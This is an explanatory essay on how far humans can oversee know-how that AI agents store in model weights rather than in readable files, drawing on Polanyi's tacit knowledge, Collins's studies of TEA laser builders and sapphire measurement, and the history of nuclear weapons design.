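# Human oversight of AI know-how that no person has written down

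## What overseers do with written know-how, and where AI systems keep theirs

Know-how is the ability to carry out a task, whether or not anyone can state how to do it. Inspectors, auditors and managers, who answer for other people's work, have long tried to get some of that know-how onto paper, because they can check a written procedure without watching the worker. An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) joined to software that lets it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. Agents now build up know-how of their own. They write some of it into text files, and some is stored in the numbers inside a neural network, which nobody can read directly. A central question for human oversight of AI is how much ordinary supervision is still possible when the know-how is stored in those numbers.

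A shop's returns procedure shows how written know-how differs from know-how held by a person or a neural network. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of how agents store information, uses a rule of this sort: a customer whose item arrived damaged gets an express replacement if the claim comes within seven days. A manual can state the rule in one sentence. A clerk with ten years at the returns desk may never open the manual. She looks at the box, asks a question and decides, but she may be unable to tell a new colleague how she distinguishes damage in transit from damage the customer caused. A neural network trained on the shop's old cases may reach the same decisions, but it stores what it learned as numbers, with no written statement of the seven-day rule. An auditor who wants to know the shop's policy can read the manual, or can interview the clerk and may get a useful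 answer. The auditor can neither read the network's policy nor interview the network about it.

### Tacit and explicit knowledge

The vocabulary for the clerk's position comes from Michael Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), which starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people recognize a familiar face at once but usually cannot say how. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) had already illustrated this with a method used by British police. They kept a slide file of 550 facial characteristics, such as sets of eyes, lips and chins. A witness chose the nearest match for each feature, and the police assembled the choices into a composite picture, which could serve only as one clue among others. Polanyi observed that any description of a face fits millions of other people, yet the witness could tell the right person from all of them at a glance.

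Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi later defined explicit and tacit knowledge for their study of nuclear weapons, and Carrigan (2007) quotes their definitions in *Learning to build the bomb*. Explicit knowledge is information or instructions that people can formulate in words or symbols, and so can store and copy without the person who holds it. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Codification is turning tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge, such as a procedure, a rule or a program.

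The parenthesis in that definition covers two situations that an overseer needs to distinguish. In the first, nobody has written the knowledge down yet. Carrigan tells how Iran's engineers had all the materials and plenty of information for building centrifuges, but still lost a significant number of machines that went out of balance and, in the words of the head of the country's atomic agency, "turned to powder". They eventually found that technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, and traces of sweat and skin are enough to unbalance a rotor that spins 60,000 to 80,000 times a minute. The missing knowledge could be written as a short instruction to wear fabric gloves. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, describes a case that took longer to resolve. When the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA,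 was new, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine for it.

Polanyi meant something stronger. A cyclist keeps her balance without knowing how. He granted that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts involved, but held that they are always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered every fragment must still find the knack of putting them together. He thought teaching was incomplete in the same way, because an instruction works only through the pupil's own intelligent effort to follow it, and the pupil discovers through that effort what the teacher could not say. On this view, even the returns manual has a tacit part. Its reader must be able to recognise damage to apply the word "damaged", and a longer definition only adds more words that require the same kind of recognition.

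This argument shows that every document depends on its reader's skill, but not that any particular piece of know-how must stay unwritten. Polanyi concedes this in his remarks on motion studies. Before the study, the cyclist could not tell what her muscles were doing, but afterwards an observer can tell part of it. His claim is about the performer, so an outsider with instruments may be able to write down what the performer cannot. How much an outsider can write down varies from skill to skill, which is why the sociologist Harry Collins later sorted tacit knowledge into kinds. Writing know-how down also has drawbacks, some of which fall on the worker.

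The idea was connected to oversight from the beginning. Dennis explains that Polanyi feared government planning of science, and that the idea of knowledge too personal for a state to possess gave him a reason to say that only practising scientists could manage research. If the knowledge could not leave the scientist, officials could not inspect it.

### Written is not the same as understood

Overseeing AI requires a third category besides tacit and explicit know-how, for know-how that is written down but that no person understands. Explicit know-how, such as the returns manual, is both written and understood. The clerk's ability to spot damage in transit is tacit because it isn't written at all. A familiar example of the third category is a compiled computer program whose owner has lost the source code. The file contains every instruction and the machine carries each one out correctly, but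 nobody at the company can explain how the program arrives at an invoice total.

Such a program does not fit easily into MacKenzie and Spinardi's definitions, in which people can store and copy explicit knowledge because somebody has put it into words or symbols. A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the network does, and nobody has put their contents into words or symbols. Yet anyone with access can copy the file of weights to another computer, and the whole competence goes with it, which has never been true of a clerk. Reading the weights is still closer to reading a clerk's know-how than to reading a document.

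Legibility is therefore the property that matters to an overseer. Something is legible if a competent person can read and understand it in the time available. This is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. A thousand-page manual is legible to a team with a month, but hardly legible to one inspector with an afternoon.

### Six uses of a document

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of a report by the British government's AI Security Institute, divides AI oversight into three stages: auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. Written know-how helps at every stage, in six ways that the returns manual can illustrate.

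An overseer can read written know-how before it is used. A manager who reads the manual before the desk opens may notice that it has no clause for broken glass, and can add one before anybody is hurt. An overseer can also compare versions. If last year's manual set the limit at seven days and this year's sets it at fourteen, a line-by-line comparison shows the change at once, and someone can ask who approved it.

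When something goes wrong, the document helps to trace the failure. If the desk refuses a valid claim on day five, an investigator can look up the clause that applied and learn whether the clause was wrong or the clerk departed from it. The two faults call for different remedies. Overseers can also use the table of contents to list what the holder of the know-how can do. If the manual has no chapter on imported goods, the desk has no official procedure for them, and a manager planning to sell imports knows to write one.

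Documents also let an overseer limit who gets the know-how. The chapter on detecting fraudulent claims can stay in a locked drawer. Governments do this on a larger scale, and with reason, since a document that is easy for an inspector to copy is also easy for a thief to copy. Carrigan recounts that when Soviet spies stole American blueprints during the Second World War, the Soviet Union gained explicit knowledge that it used in its early nuclear experiments. Finally, an overseer can correct or remove one part of a document without changing the rest. Striking out the clause on express replacements leaves the refund rules as they were.

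All this assumes that the desk follows the manual. If practice has drifted from it, a manager who consults the manual will get wrong answers on most of these points and may not notice. The table of contents also omits the clerk's unwritten skill, so it is always a somewhat incomplete list of what the desk can do.

Researchers on AI memory have raised much the same concerns from the engineering side. In *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) compare ways of storing what a language model learns. They ask, among other things, whether someone can correct a harmful memory without side effects, and how a system can prove what it stored and delete it on request.

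### Where an agent keeps what it learns

Du describes an agent's working cycle with two equations, lightly rearranged here:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ; θ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t the agent receives an input x, such as a customer's message. A reading process R fetches whatever seems relevant from the stored memory M. The model π, with weights θ, combines the input, the fetched material and the current goals g to produce an action a. In the second equation, an updating process U then revises the memory based on the action, the feedback o from the environment, and any reward signal r. U can summarise, merge and delete as well as add. The update does not change the weights θ, which appear in the first equation.

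An agent can keep what it learns in four places. The first is the current input, which is everything the model receives at one step, including instructions, the conversation so far and fetched documents. A person can read all of it, but its size is limited and it disappears with the session unless something saves it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) compares the start of each new session to partial amnesia.

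Memory notes are stored in M and remain after the session ends. They record what happened or what is usually true. In Du's example, a user corrects the format of a date on three separate days, and the three records may later become one general note about the user's preferred format.

Skill files are also part of M, but they hold procedures. A skill file is a stored text, often with scripts, explaining how to do a kind of task, and the agent loads it when needed. Du's clearest example is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and saves each routine that passes a check as runnable code, indexed by a plain-language description. Zhou and colleagues count a repeated pattern in an agent's records as memory until the system turns it into explicit guidance for reuse, after which they count it as a skill.

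The fourth place is the model's weights. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), an early framework for describing such systems, divides an agent's procedures into implicit knowledge in the model's weights and explicit knowledge in the agent's code, terms close to Polanyi's. Most agents in use cannot add to the implicit part by themselves. As *Memento-Skills* (2026) explains, constant retraining is expensive and complex, so developers usually deploy a model with fixed weights, and anything it learns on the job has to come through the input or an outside memory.

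Developers can still choose to train the model further on what its agents have collected. In one form of this training, called internalisation, the effect of a skill file is moved into the weights so that the model no longer needs the file. The appeal is partly practical. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) points out that an outside store grows with every experience while the weights stay the same size, and Zhou and colleagues add that a model working from its weights is fast because it has nothing to look up. But internalisation has a drawback for overseers. According to *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026), it puts a procedure into the weights without making it possible to inspect the procedure or divide it into parts.

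### How training changes weights

A network small enough to work through by hand shows why training leaves no description behind. Let it decide returns from two inputs: d, which is 1 if the item arrived damaged and 0 if not, and n, the number of days since delivery. It has two weights, v and w, and computes a score:

score = v × d + w × n

If the score is above zero, the shop sends a replacement. Training starts from arbitrary weights, say 1 and 1, and a pile of old cases with the clerk's decisions attached. In the first case a damaged item came back on day ten and the clerk refused it. The network's score is 1 + 10 = 11, so it approves, which is wrong. The training program now works out how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts each one a little in the direction that reduces the error:

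new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

Both weights fall, and w falls ten times as far as v because the network had multiplied it by ten. The program then takes the next case. After many thousands of cases, the weights may settle at 15 and −2. A damaged item now scores 15 − 14 = 1 on day seven and passes, but scores −1 on day eight and fails. An undamaged item never scores above zero. The network has learned the shop's rule, though the procedure has produced only a new pair of numbers.

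With two weights and labelled inputs, a person can work backwards from the weights to the rule. Fifteen divided by two is 7.5, so the limit falls between day seven and day eight. But comparing versions is already awkward at this size. Weights of 30 and −4 give exactly the same decisions as 15 and −2, so two networks can differ in every weight and still apply the same policy. Yet changing a single weight from 15 to 17 extends the limit by a day.

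Large language models have billions of weights or more, arranged in many layers, and each layer works on the results of the one before. Nobody labels these intermediate results, called activations. If such a model has learned the seven-day limit, the limit need not be stored in any single weight, and the weights that store it may also be used for unrelated tasks. Zhou and colleagues say that a model's behaviour is hard to audit because the relevant knowledge is distributed across the weights rather than held in separate modules that someone could inspect.

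The file of weights is nonetheless a complete record. Together with the program that runs the network, it fixes the calculation for every possible input, and a person could in principle do the arithmetic on paper. Polanyi described a similar gap in anatomy. Someone could have a thousand thin cross sections of the body, which fully determine where each organ lies, and still lack a surgeon's grasp of how the organs fit together. An overseer needs that kind of grasp to read a procedure before it is used, and having the complete record does not supply it, even if a critic can fairly argue that slices which determine the arrangement already make it explicit.

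Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal computation, want to supply that grasp from outside, much as a motion study does for a cyclist. They have one advantage over Polanyi's observers, because recording a network's activations does not disturb its output, whereas a cyclist who attends to her own muscles loses her balance. In a passage quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), Elhage and colleagues liken the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They add that developers and users routinely discover abilities in a model years after its training, which matters for listing what a model can do.

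Researchers disagree about how legible weights can become. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team at the AI company Anthropic has shifted away from its long-term programme of fully explaining how networks work, towards research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Cammarata is more hopeful. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* offers the working hypothesis that people can now understand most individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, even in very large models. One of the neurons he describes responds to text about the Titanic. Knowing what that neuron detects makes the network more legible, but a procedure such as handling a return would involve many neurons acting in sequence, and an overseer would need to know how they work together.

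## Building a laser from published papers, 1970 to 1974

A written procedure helps an overseer only if it contains what the work requires. One way to test this is to give the procedure to a competent stranger who can't consult its author, and see whether the stranger can do the work. Physicists who wanted to build a new kind of laser in the early 1970s unintentionally ran this test. The sociologist Harry Collins followed their attempts in *The TEA Set* (1974), and nobody he spoke to had got the laser working from written sources alone.

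### The device and the study

A gas laser runs an electric current through a gas to excite its molecules. Raising the pressure adds molecules and makes more power available, but it also makes the current likely to collapse into an arc, a thin bright spark. *Discharge Characteristics of a Carbon Dioxide TEA Laser* (Bishop, 1972), a US Navy thesis, explains that an arc ruins the laser because it concentrates the energy in one narrow channel, which overheats, and leaves too little for the rest of the gas. Builders needed a glow discharge, in which the current spreads evenly through the gas.

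The Transversely Excited Atmospheric pressure CO₂ laser, or TEA laser, solved the problem by sending the current across the tube rather than along it, which kept the voltage manageable, and by making each pulse too short for an arc to form. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, first ran one in early 1968 and announced it in early 1970, after two years of official secrecy. By then, nobody else had got a gas laser to work above about half an atmosphere. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days, but the later double discharge laser, which first released a small discharge to fill the gap with electrons, could take several weeks because some parts needed complex machining.

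In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were building one. He asked each for the names of others, then checked the list with a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, a review of research grant applications and a search for papers citing the original work. He found no others. He interviewed people at all seven laboratories and later at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. He measured success by whether the laser worked, which is a stricter standard than asking physicists whether they had understood a paper and did not depend on his own judgement.

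The first journal article on the laser appeared in June 1970, and papers citing it followed at about thirteen a quarter. Several groups tried to build the laser from written sources, including unpublished drafts and internal reports, and failed. The groups that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. In Collins's diagram of the main transfers of know-how, four of the twelve links involved a person moving for a long period, for example on a student placement or a visiting fellowship.

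Every laboratory that passed on the skill had its own working laser. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had "all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed. These failures suggest that an inspector with a complete file might not be able to stand in for the builder.

### Builders who did not know what mattered

Visits often failed too, at least the first time, because the hosts did not fully understand their own machines. A physicist at Origin told Collins about another laboratory's laser that worked because of its transformer's inductance, the property of a circuit that opposes changes in current. Builders thought this inductance was insignificant, and the physicist recognized its importance only because of his earlier experience. *Design of a Double Discharge TEA CO2 Laser* (McClare, 1972), a student's project report from McMaster University in Canada,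 explains why inductance matters in general. The pulse has to end before an arc can form, and low inductance in the circuit keeps the pulse short.

The electrodes caused more trouble. One source laboratory supplied the equations for a curved shape called a Rogowski profile and left the impression that machinists had to follow it very closely. A laboratory that tried this could not overcome the difficulties. Another British laboratory had shaped its electrodes roughly, with templates and a file, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both sets worked well. Collins thought that sharing these results could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

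The shape did matter to some extent. McClare cast his electrodes from a wooden pattern, smoothed them with emery paper and left a few pinholes in the surface, and they worked well enough that he made no further improvements. But when he tried narrower electrodes with more sharply curved edges, arcs formed at the edges. The builders who struggled with the Rogowski profile had equations they could calculate to any number of decimal places, but no statement of how many they needed.

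Another British group, which entered the field too late for Collins's sample, built what they took to be an exact copy of a laser that worked elsewhere. Theirs did not work, and they gave up without finding out why. They could only have matched the features they thought to check, and one that nobody thought to check may have made the difference. Even successful builders understood their lasers poorly. One told Collins he had four conflicting theories of how the double discharge laser worked. Another said big lasers ran perhaps one day in five. In December 1972, Bishop complained that researchers, in their rush to develop these lasers, had put very little effort into understanding the discharge.

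### Secrecy and ignorance

Laboratories withheld some of the missing information on purpose. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article always proves you have done the thing but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some hosts showed visitors only part of the apparatus. Others answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing, which kept information back because visitors rarely know what to ask. The motive was competition, above all among university groups who feared that larger laboratories would take their ideas. Collins found no evidence of military or industrial secrecy about the laser's design in Britain. The most helpful British source was a government defence laboratory, which was so far ahead that it had little to lose by sharing.

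When a paper does not lead to a working laser, a reader cannot tell whether secrecy or ignorance is to blame. The failures of the early papers therefore cannot show how much each contributed. Cases in which the source wanted to help are more informative. The laboratory that supplied the Rogowski equations shared what it had and still misled people about the tolerances. Origin sold patent rights to a manufacturer, so it had a commercial interest in seeing the laser built, and it provided continuing advice as well as engineers' drawings. This suggests, but does not prove, that Origin did not expect the drawings to be enough.

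The difference matters for oversight. An authority with legal powers can order a laboratory to hand over what it is hiding, but not to disclose something nobody there has noticed, such as the fact that a transformer's inductance is critical.

### Measuring sapphire

Collins later studied a case in which the two sides came to co-operate closely. It concerned the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire, which measures how slowly a vibration in the crystal dies away. If a crystal vibrates f times a second, the time it takes for the vibration to fall to half its size is approximately

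t = 0.22 × Q / f

Collins (2001) recounts in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that a team led by Vladimir Braginsky at Moscow State University had reported Q values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. The crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so at that Q the vibration takes about 37 minutes to halve. For some twenty years, nobody outside Moscow measured a Q above about 5 × 10⁷, at which the vibration halves in under five minutes. Physicists wanted to know sapphire's Q because they were choosing a mirror material for gravitational-wave detectors, and a higher Q means less noise.

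The experimenter hangs the sapphire crystal in a loop of thread, pumps the air out of the chamber, sets the crystal ringing with an electric field and records how the vibration fades. Energy that escapes into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the vibration fade faster, so mistakes nearly always lower the reading. A low reading might mean poor sapphire or poor technique. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian figures, and others suspected the Russians had special crystals grown for military use.

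In the summer of 1998 a group from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow group then spent three weeks trying twenty ways of suspending a piece of sapphire that Checkhov had left behind, but never measured a Q above about 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said. They still trusted him because they had seen how carefully he worked. In June 1999, after he had spent another week with them, they measured a Q above 10⁸. One of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

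Collins identified five kinds of knowledge that can fail to pass between laboratories. The first is concealed knowledge, which the holder keeps back or a journal has no room for. The second is mismatched salience, where the two sides pay attention to different variables, so an important detail is neither mentioned nor asked about. For example, Checkhov used very short threads, which are less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. The Glasgow group had used longer ones, comparable to those planned for the full-size detectors. A diagram in a book by Braginsky and his colleagues showed a very short thread, but a reader could easily have assumed the diagram was only schematic.

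Ostensive knowledge has to be shown or felt, because words and pictures do not convey it. The same book mentions that a film of grease, such as pork fat, is important where the thread touches the crystal, but it could not convey the right amount. The thread sticks and slips if there is too little grease, and the crystal wobbles if there is too much. A Glasgow experimenter told Collins that he judged the amount by looking at the band of grease left on the crystal. Checkhov sometimes greased a thread by running it behind his ear. When the Glasgow group copied him, they discovered that only some of them had the right skin for it.

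Unrecognised knowledge passes by imitation, without either side realising that it matters. Collins saw some of this in the choice of thread and the use of grease. His last kind covers abilities that people use without knowing how, such as a native speaker's command of grammar. He found none of it passing between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared a scientific language.

The short thread and the grease were already in print before the Glasgow group went to Moscow. Checkhov gave the group a sense of which details to take literally and how much care to take over them. They also learned patience. They had been inclined to accept a value once several runs in a morning agreed, whereas Checkhov would keep making tiny adjustments for days.

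Collins proposed that papers report how hard a measurement was to make. In his invented example, the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, while a new sample now takes about seven runs of two hours each. A reader who knows this can judge how long to persist before concluding that the original result was wrong. Collins admitted that under current conventions reporting such difficulty would look like weakness. An inspector could also use these reports to see how far a procedure depends on the person carrying it out, even though the skill itself stayed unwritten.

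### Which kinds can be made explicit

Collins eventually decided that his earlier work had mixed different things. His 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, and *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, his reply to two reviewers, explains how they differ. One kind, relational tacit knowledge, is tacit "for no deep reason". It goes unsaid because someone is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to be told. People can put it into words, at least a bit at a time.

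Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, such as knowing how to balance on a bicycle. In *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, Collins and Evans give the example of the skill needed to build or handle experimental equipment. Collins thinks people could in principle make this kind explicit too, for instance by building a machine that does the job. However, an overseer may not be able to understand how such a machine works.

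Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a society and sharing its standards. Collins and Evans count the ability to judge whether another scientist is skilled and trustworthy as part of it, and the Glasgow group relied on that ability when they kept believing Checkhov. In Collins's example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the work, but somebody still has to judge how far from ideal an acceptable loaf can be. Collins holds that nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", but adds that some future genius might explain it. The three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together in one activity, and a learner cannot tell them apart by experience because each seems to require time with someone who already has it.

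### Could anyone have written it down?

In 1974 Collins argued, much as Polanyi had, that all knowledge rests partly on tacit rules that may be impossible in principle to formulate. He pointed out that even in algebra, a list of past uses of the letter x would not settle how to use it next. The laser study does not establish a claim this strong, and Collins's later view that much of what the TEA laser builders knew was relational points against it. The early papers were also a poor test of what writing can do, because researchers published them mainly to establish who had been first.

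Collins mentions a recent article that came much closer to a fair test. Published in the *Review of Scientific Instruments*, it included scale drawings, electrical layouts, coordinates, photographs, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a special machining tool. An American university laboratory was trying to build a double discharge laser from it, and Collins did not yet know the outcome. The laboratory first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. After the call, it decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium and to pay an outside firm to machine them.

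The call shows that even this article left its readers unsure which numbers to take seriously. The answer would have fit in one sentence, which the article could have included. The same is true of the instructions in the other episodes, "Keep the inductance low" and "banister rail will do", and McClare had written down the general point about inductance by November 1972. In 1971 the builders mainly lacked the knowledge that these sentences needed writing, and they got it from failures and from comparing one another's machines. Collins himself accepted that a laboratory might yet build the laser from published sources, or reinvent it without reading anything. In the sapphire case, an Australian group published an independent confirmation, using tungsten wire, in a brief report in July 1999.

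So the study supports only the narrower conclusion that, while a technique is new, its best practitioners cannot write a sufficient account of it, because they do not know which of its many features are important. They can improve the account as they find out. For the same reason, a description of a bomb may not be enough for someone to copy it.

If secrecy and novelty were the whole explanation, written instructions should work much better where scientists are trying to be open about established methods. Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Replication After Collins*, tested something close to this by following 16 attempts to repeat well-known studies, mostly in psychology, under a Dutch funding programme. They interviewed the leader of every project and about 20 other researchers, and observed the work in six experiments. The researchers repeating the studies at first expected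 to follow the original protocol exactly, but many had to consult the original authors. One said of the instructions, "Every time I read it, I read something different." Another thought the original paper was good but could not have repeated its analysis without talking to the people who wrote it. The manager of a laboratory that took part in several joint replications said that even newly written protocols sometimes needed clarifying by message or video call.

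The documents were therefore not sufficient even when researchers were open, although much of what was missing could be sent by email. Other parts took practice. An assistant who had to put participants under stress learned to be strict and cold by copying her supervisor. The supervisor also liked trainees to go through the experiment as participants. A researcher training someone to use an eye tracker advised her to practise on a roommate until she got a feeling for it, and gave her three people's phone numbers in case she got stuck.

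Replication tests a document less decisively in psychology than it did for the laser. Builders could tell whether their laser worked, and anyone who doubted the Canadian design could go and see one running. A psychologist who follows a protocol and finds no effect cannot easily tell whether the protocol left something out or the original result was a fluke. Most of the Dutch researchers tried to limit later arguments by registering in advance what would count as success. In one study across several laboratories, the team still disagreed because some members decided afterwards that the registered criteria had been too strict. A failed attempt counts against a document only when there is separate evidence that the procedure works when its author carries it out.

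## Nuclear weapons design and the material called Fogbank

Nobody in Collins's study built a TEA laser from written sources alone, but the papers were short and some of their writers withheld information. Some builders of nuclear weapons had much better documents. In the second half of 1945, Soviet intelligence gave a few trusted scientists a detailed description and diagram of the first American atomic bomb, supplied by Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had helped design it. The scientists decided to build a copy, which took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original.

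In 1995, MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi published a study of such cases, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996). They asked how much of the know-how behind nuclear weapons people can write down, and what would happen to the rest if everyone stopped making the weapons.

### The uninvention claim

The conventional view in 1995 was that nobody could uninvent nuclear weapons, and one group of prominent American scholars compared their discovery to that of fire. MacKenzie and Spinardi replied that this view treats all the relevant knowledge as impersonal and cumulative. They accepted that explicit knowledge is hard to lose once it is widely copied, and that much of the relevant physics had long been public. But people have to pass on tacit knowledge in person. A skill decays if nobody practises it, and it can die out if its holders train no successors. Archaeologists who taught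 themselves to make Stone Age flint tools believe they have recovered a lost skill, but they cannot be certain that they work the stone as the original toolmakers did.

The claim about uninvention is conditional. Suppose that designing and producing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge held by particular people. If all design and production then stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, that knowledge might vanish. People could still make the weapons again, but not just by copying the surviving objects, diagrams and instructions. As the two authors put it, "In a sense, they would have to be reinvented." They did not say that reinvention would be impossible, and they took no position on whether such a pause was likely or desirable. Most of their study concerns whether tacit knowledge really is crucial to the work, as the claim supposes.

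### A laboratory that outgrew its plan

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, opened in 1943. Most of the necessary physics was already known, and in April the physicist Robert Serber summarised it for the first recruits in five lectures. Some physicists expected the rest of the work to be simple. Edward Teller recalled that his friend Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised him not to join because building a bomb would be "easy and obvious" once the factories had made enough nuclear material.

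J. Robert Oppenheimer estimated in May 1942 that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. That autumn the experimental physicist John Manley planned a laboratory for 43 people: six theoretical physicists with six assistants, twelve experimentalists with fourteen assistants, and five secretaries. Oppenheimer, who would become the laboratory's director, enlarged the plan only slightly. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

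Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but the practical work was also far harder than the physicists had expected. They had assumed that the armed forces could supply one major component almost ready-made, but the laboratory designed and tested most of it. In 1944 they learned that plutonium from the new reactors differed in an important way from the tiny samples they had studied, and they abandoned one of their planned weapons. The alternative relied on a branch of physics they knew less well. They approached it too formally until Geoffrey Taylor, a very experienced British specialist, joined the discussions and supplied most of the "simple intuitive considerations which give true physical understanding".

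The laboratory could not rely on intuition alone, so it also made calculations. It had punched-card machines but did not fully trust their results. For weeks a group of women, most of them married to the scientists, did the arithmetic on hand-operated calculators. Each woman did one operation, such as adding or cubing.

In a summary for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that technological skill had mattered as much as nuclear physics. This history shows that most of the work remained even when the theory was nearly complete, but it doesn't show that the missing knowledge was tacit. Perhaps metallurgists and engineers could have written down everything they contributed, in which case the physicists lacked only other people's explicit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi raised this possibility and thought the historical record pointed the other way, but they called their conclusion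 tentative because historians had not studied the record with this question in mind.

### Judgment and the simulation programs

By the late 1980s, computer programs did the calculations for nuclear weapons design, and the work had become so routine that some people in the laboratories found it dull. That made the field a good test of whether codified knowledge could replace a designer's personal skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, most of them American, including designers and computer specialists. They kept to unclassified matters and asked how people design weapons, not what any weapon contains.

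A modern American computer program for weapons design typically had between 100,000 and a million lines of code. It drew on well-established physics, but the designers said nobody could calculate a weapon's behaviour from the physics alone. One said they could not even write down all the relevant equations, let alone solve them. By one estimate, the programs accounted for 95 percent of the physical phenomena at best and sometimes only 50 percent.

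Designers therefore adjusted the programs to fit the results of nuclear tests. They could not get every number a program needed from theory, so they estimated some from test measurements. They used a new program only after it reproduced the results of earlier tests. Even then, its predictions for the next test were almost never exact. Designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if the energy released came within 25 percent of it.

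A correct prediction did not prove that a computer program was right. A test mostly measured the total effect of everything that happened in a very short time, and different models could give the same total. For example, one program might attribute 60 units of energy to one process and 40 to a second, while another program does the reverse. Both predict 100, so a test result of 100 fits both. If a change to the device then halves the contribution of the first process, the first program predicts 70 and the other 80, and at least one of them is wrong. A designer told interviewers that a model could look fine in one set of circumstances and be completely wrong in another, "and you don't know what those circumstances are". Between 10 and 30 percent of American tests were meant to improve understanding rather than to try out a weapon, but these were limited too, because the explosion quickly destroyed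 nearby instruments, and instruments inside the device would have stopped it working.

Designers filled the gap with judgment, a feel for what would work and which parts of a program to trust. They developed it over years of work with the theory, the programs, the production plants and the test results. One designer tried to write all of it down in a classified textbook but could not, because "it's too dynamic." A newcomer with a background in the right areas of physics took about five years to become useful, and full training could take ten. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another put the late-1980s figure at about seventy.

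Designers also relied on each other's judgment. Younger designers took their simulation results to senior colleagues who had experience with nuclear tests, and no design went into production without intensive review. One designer estimated that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the test schedule.

Production also needed judgment. Parts inevitably picked up small nicks and scratches, and discarding or fully testing every marked part would have cost too much. The plants instead sent reports to the laboratories, where designers decided which marks mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, handled about 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system. For one production step, the makers tried several instruments to judge whether a surface was clean and found none as good as the human eye. According to one account from inside the weapons programme,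 documentation "has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication", and workers in the plants learned to fill the gaps. An inspector who compared a weapon with its specification would have missed whatever the workers had added to make it function.

### Copies that took as long as the original

Designers may exaggerate when they describe their own skill, so MacKenzie and Spinardi also examined how the ability to build nuclear weapons spread. If documents were enough, a team that had them and the materials should have found the work straightforward.

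Livermore had formal access to Los Alamos's documents from its founding in 1952, but few of its staff had designed a weapon before, and bad relations between the two laboratories made it hard for them to work together in person. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed, and the first left the tower that held the device standing. It had no successful test until March 1955. These failures are weaker evidence for the importance of unwritten knowledge than they seem, because Livermore had deliberately tried something new, and a copy of an existing weapon might have worked.

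The Soviet scientists did mean to copy the design that Fuchs had described. When their leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people to staff a design centre, officials questioned why he needed so many, and he eventually needed many times that number. By his account, Fuchs's information did not substantially reduce the experimental work, because his team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. The information mainly gave them the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once. They may have repeated some of the work because nobody could be sure that a stolen document was accurate, rather than because anything was missing from it.

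The British had explicit knowledge and also about twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. After the United States ended the collaboration in 1946, these scientists helped compile a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the American work. Building a British weapon still took five years. In 1944 planners had expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of whom worked on weapons. The team also changed the design twice, the first time because of a safety worry, so the final weapon was not a copy of the American one.

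According to American officials, China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a weapon that China had already tested, but the Pakistanis still needed several years to master part of the design. One official reportedly said that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try".

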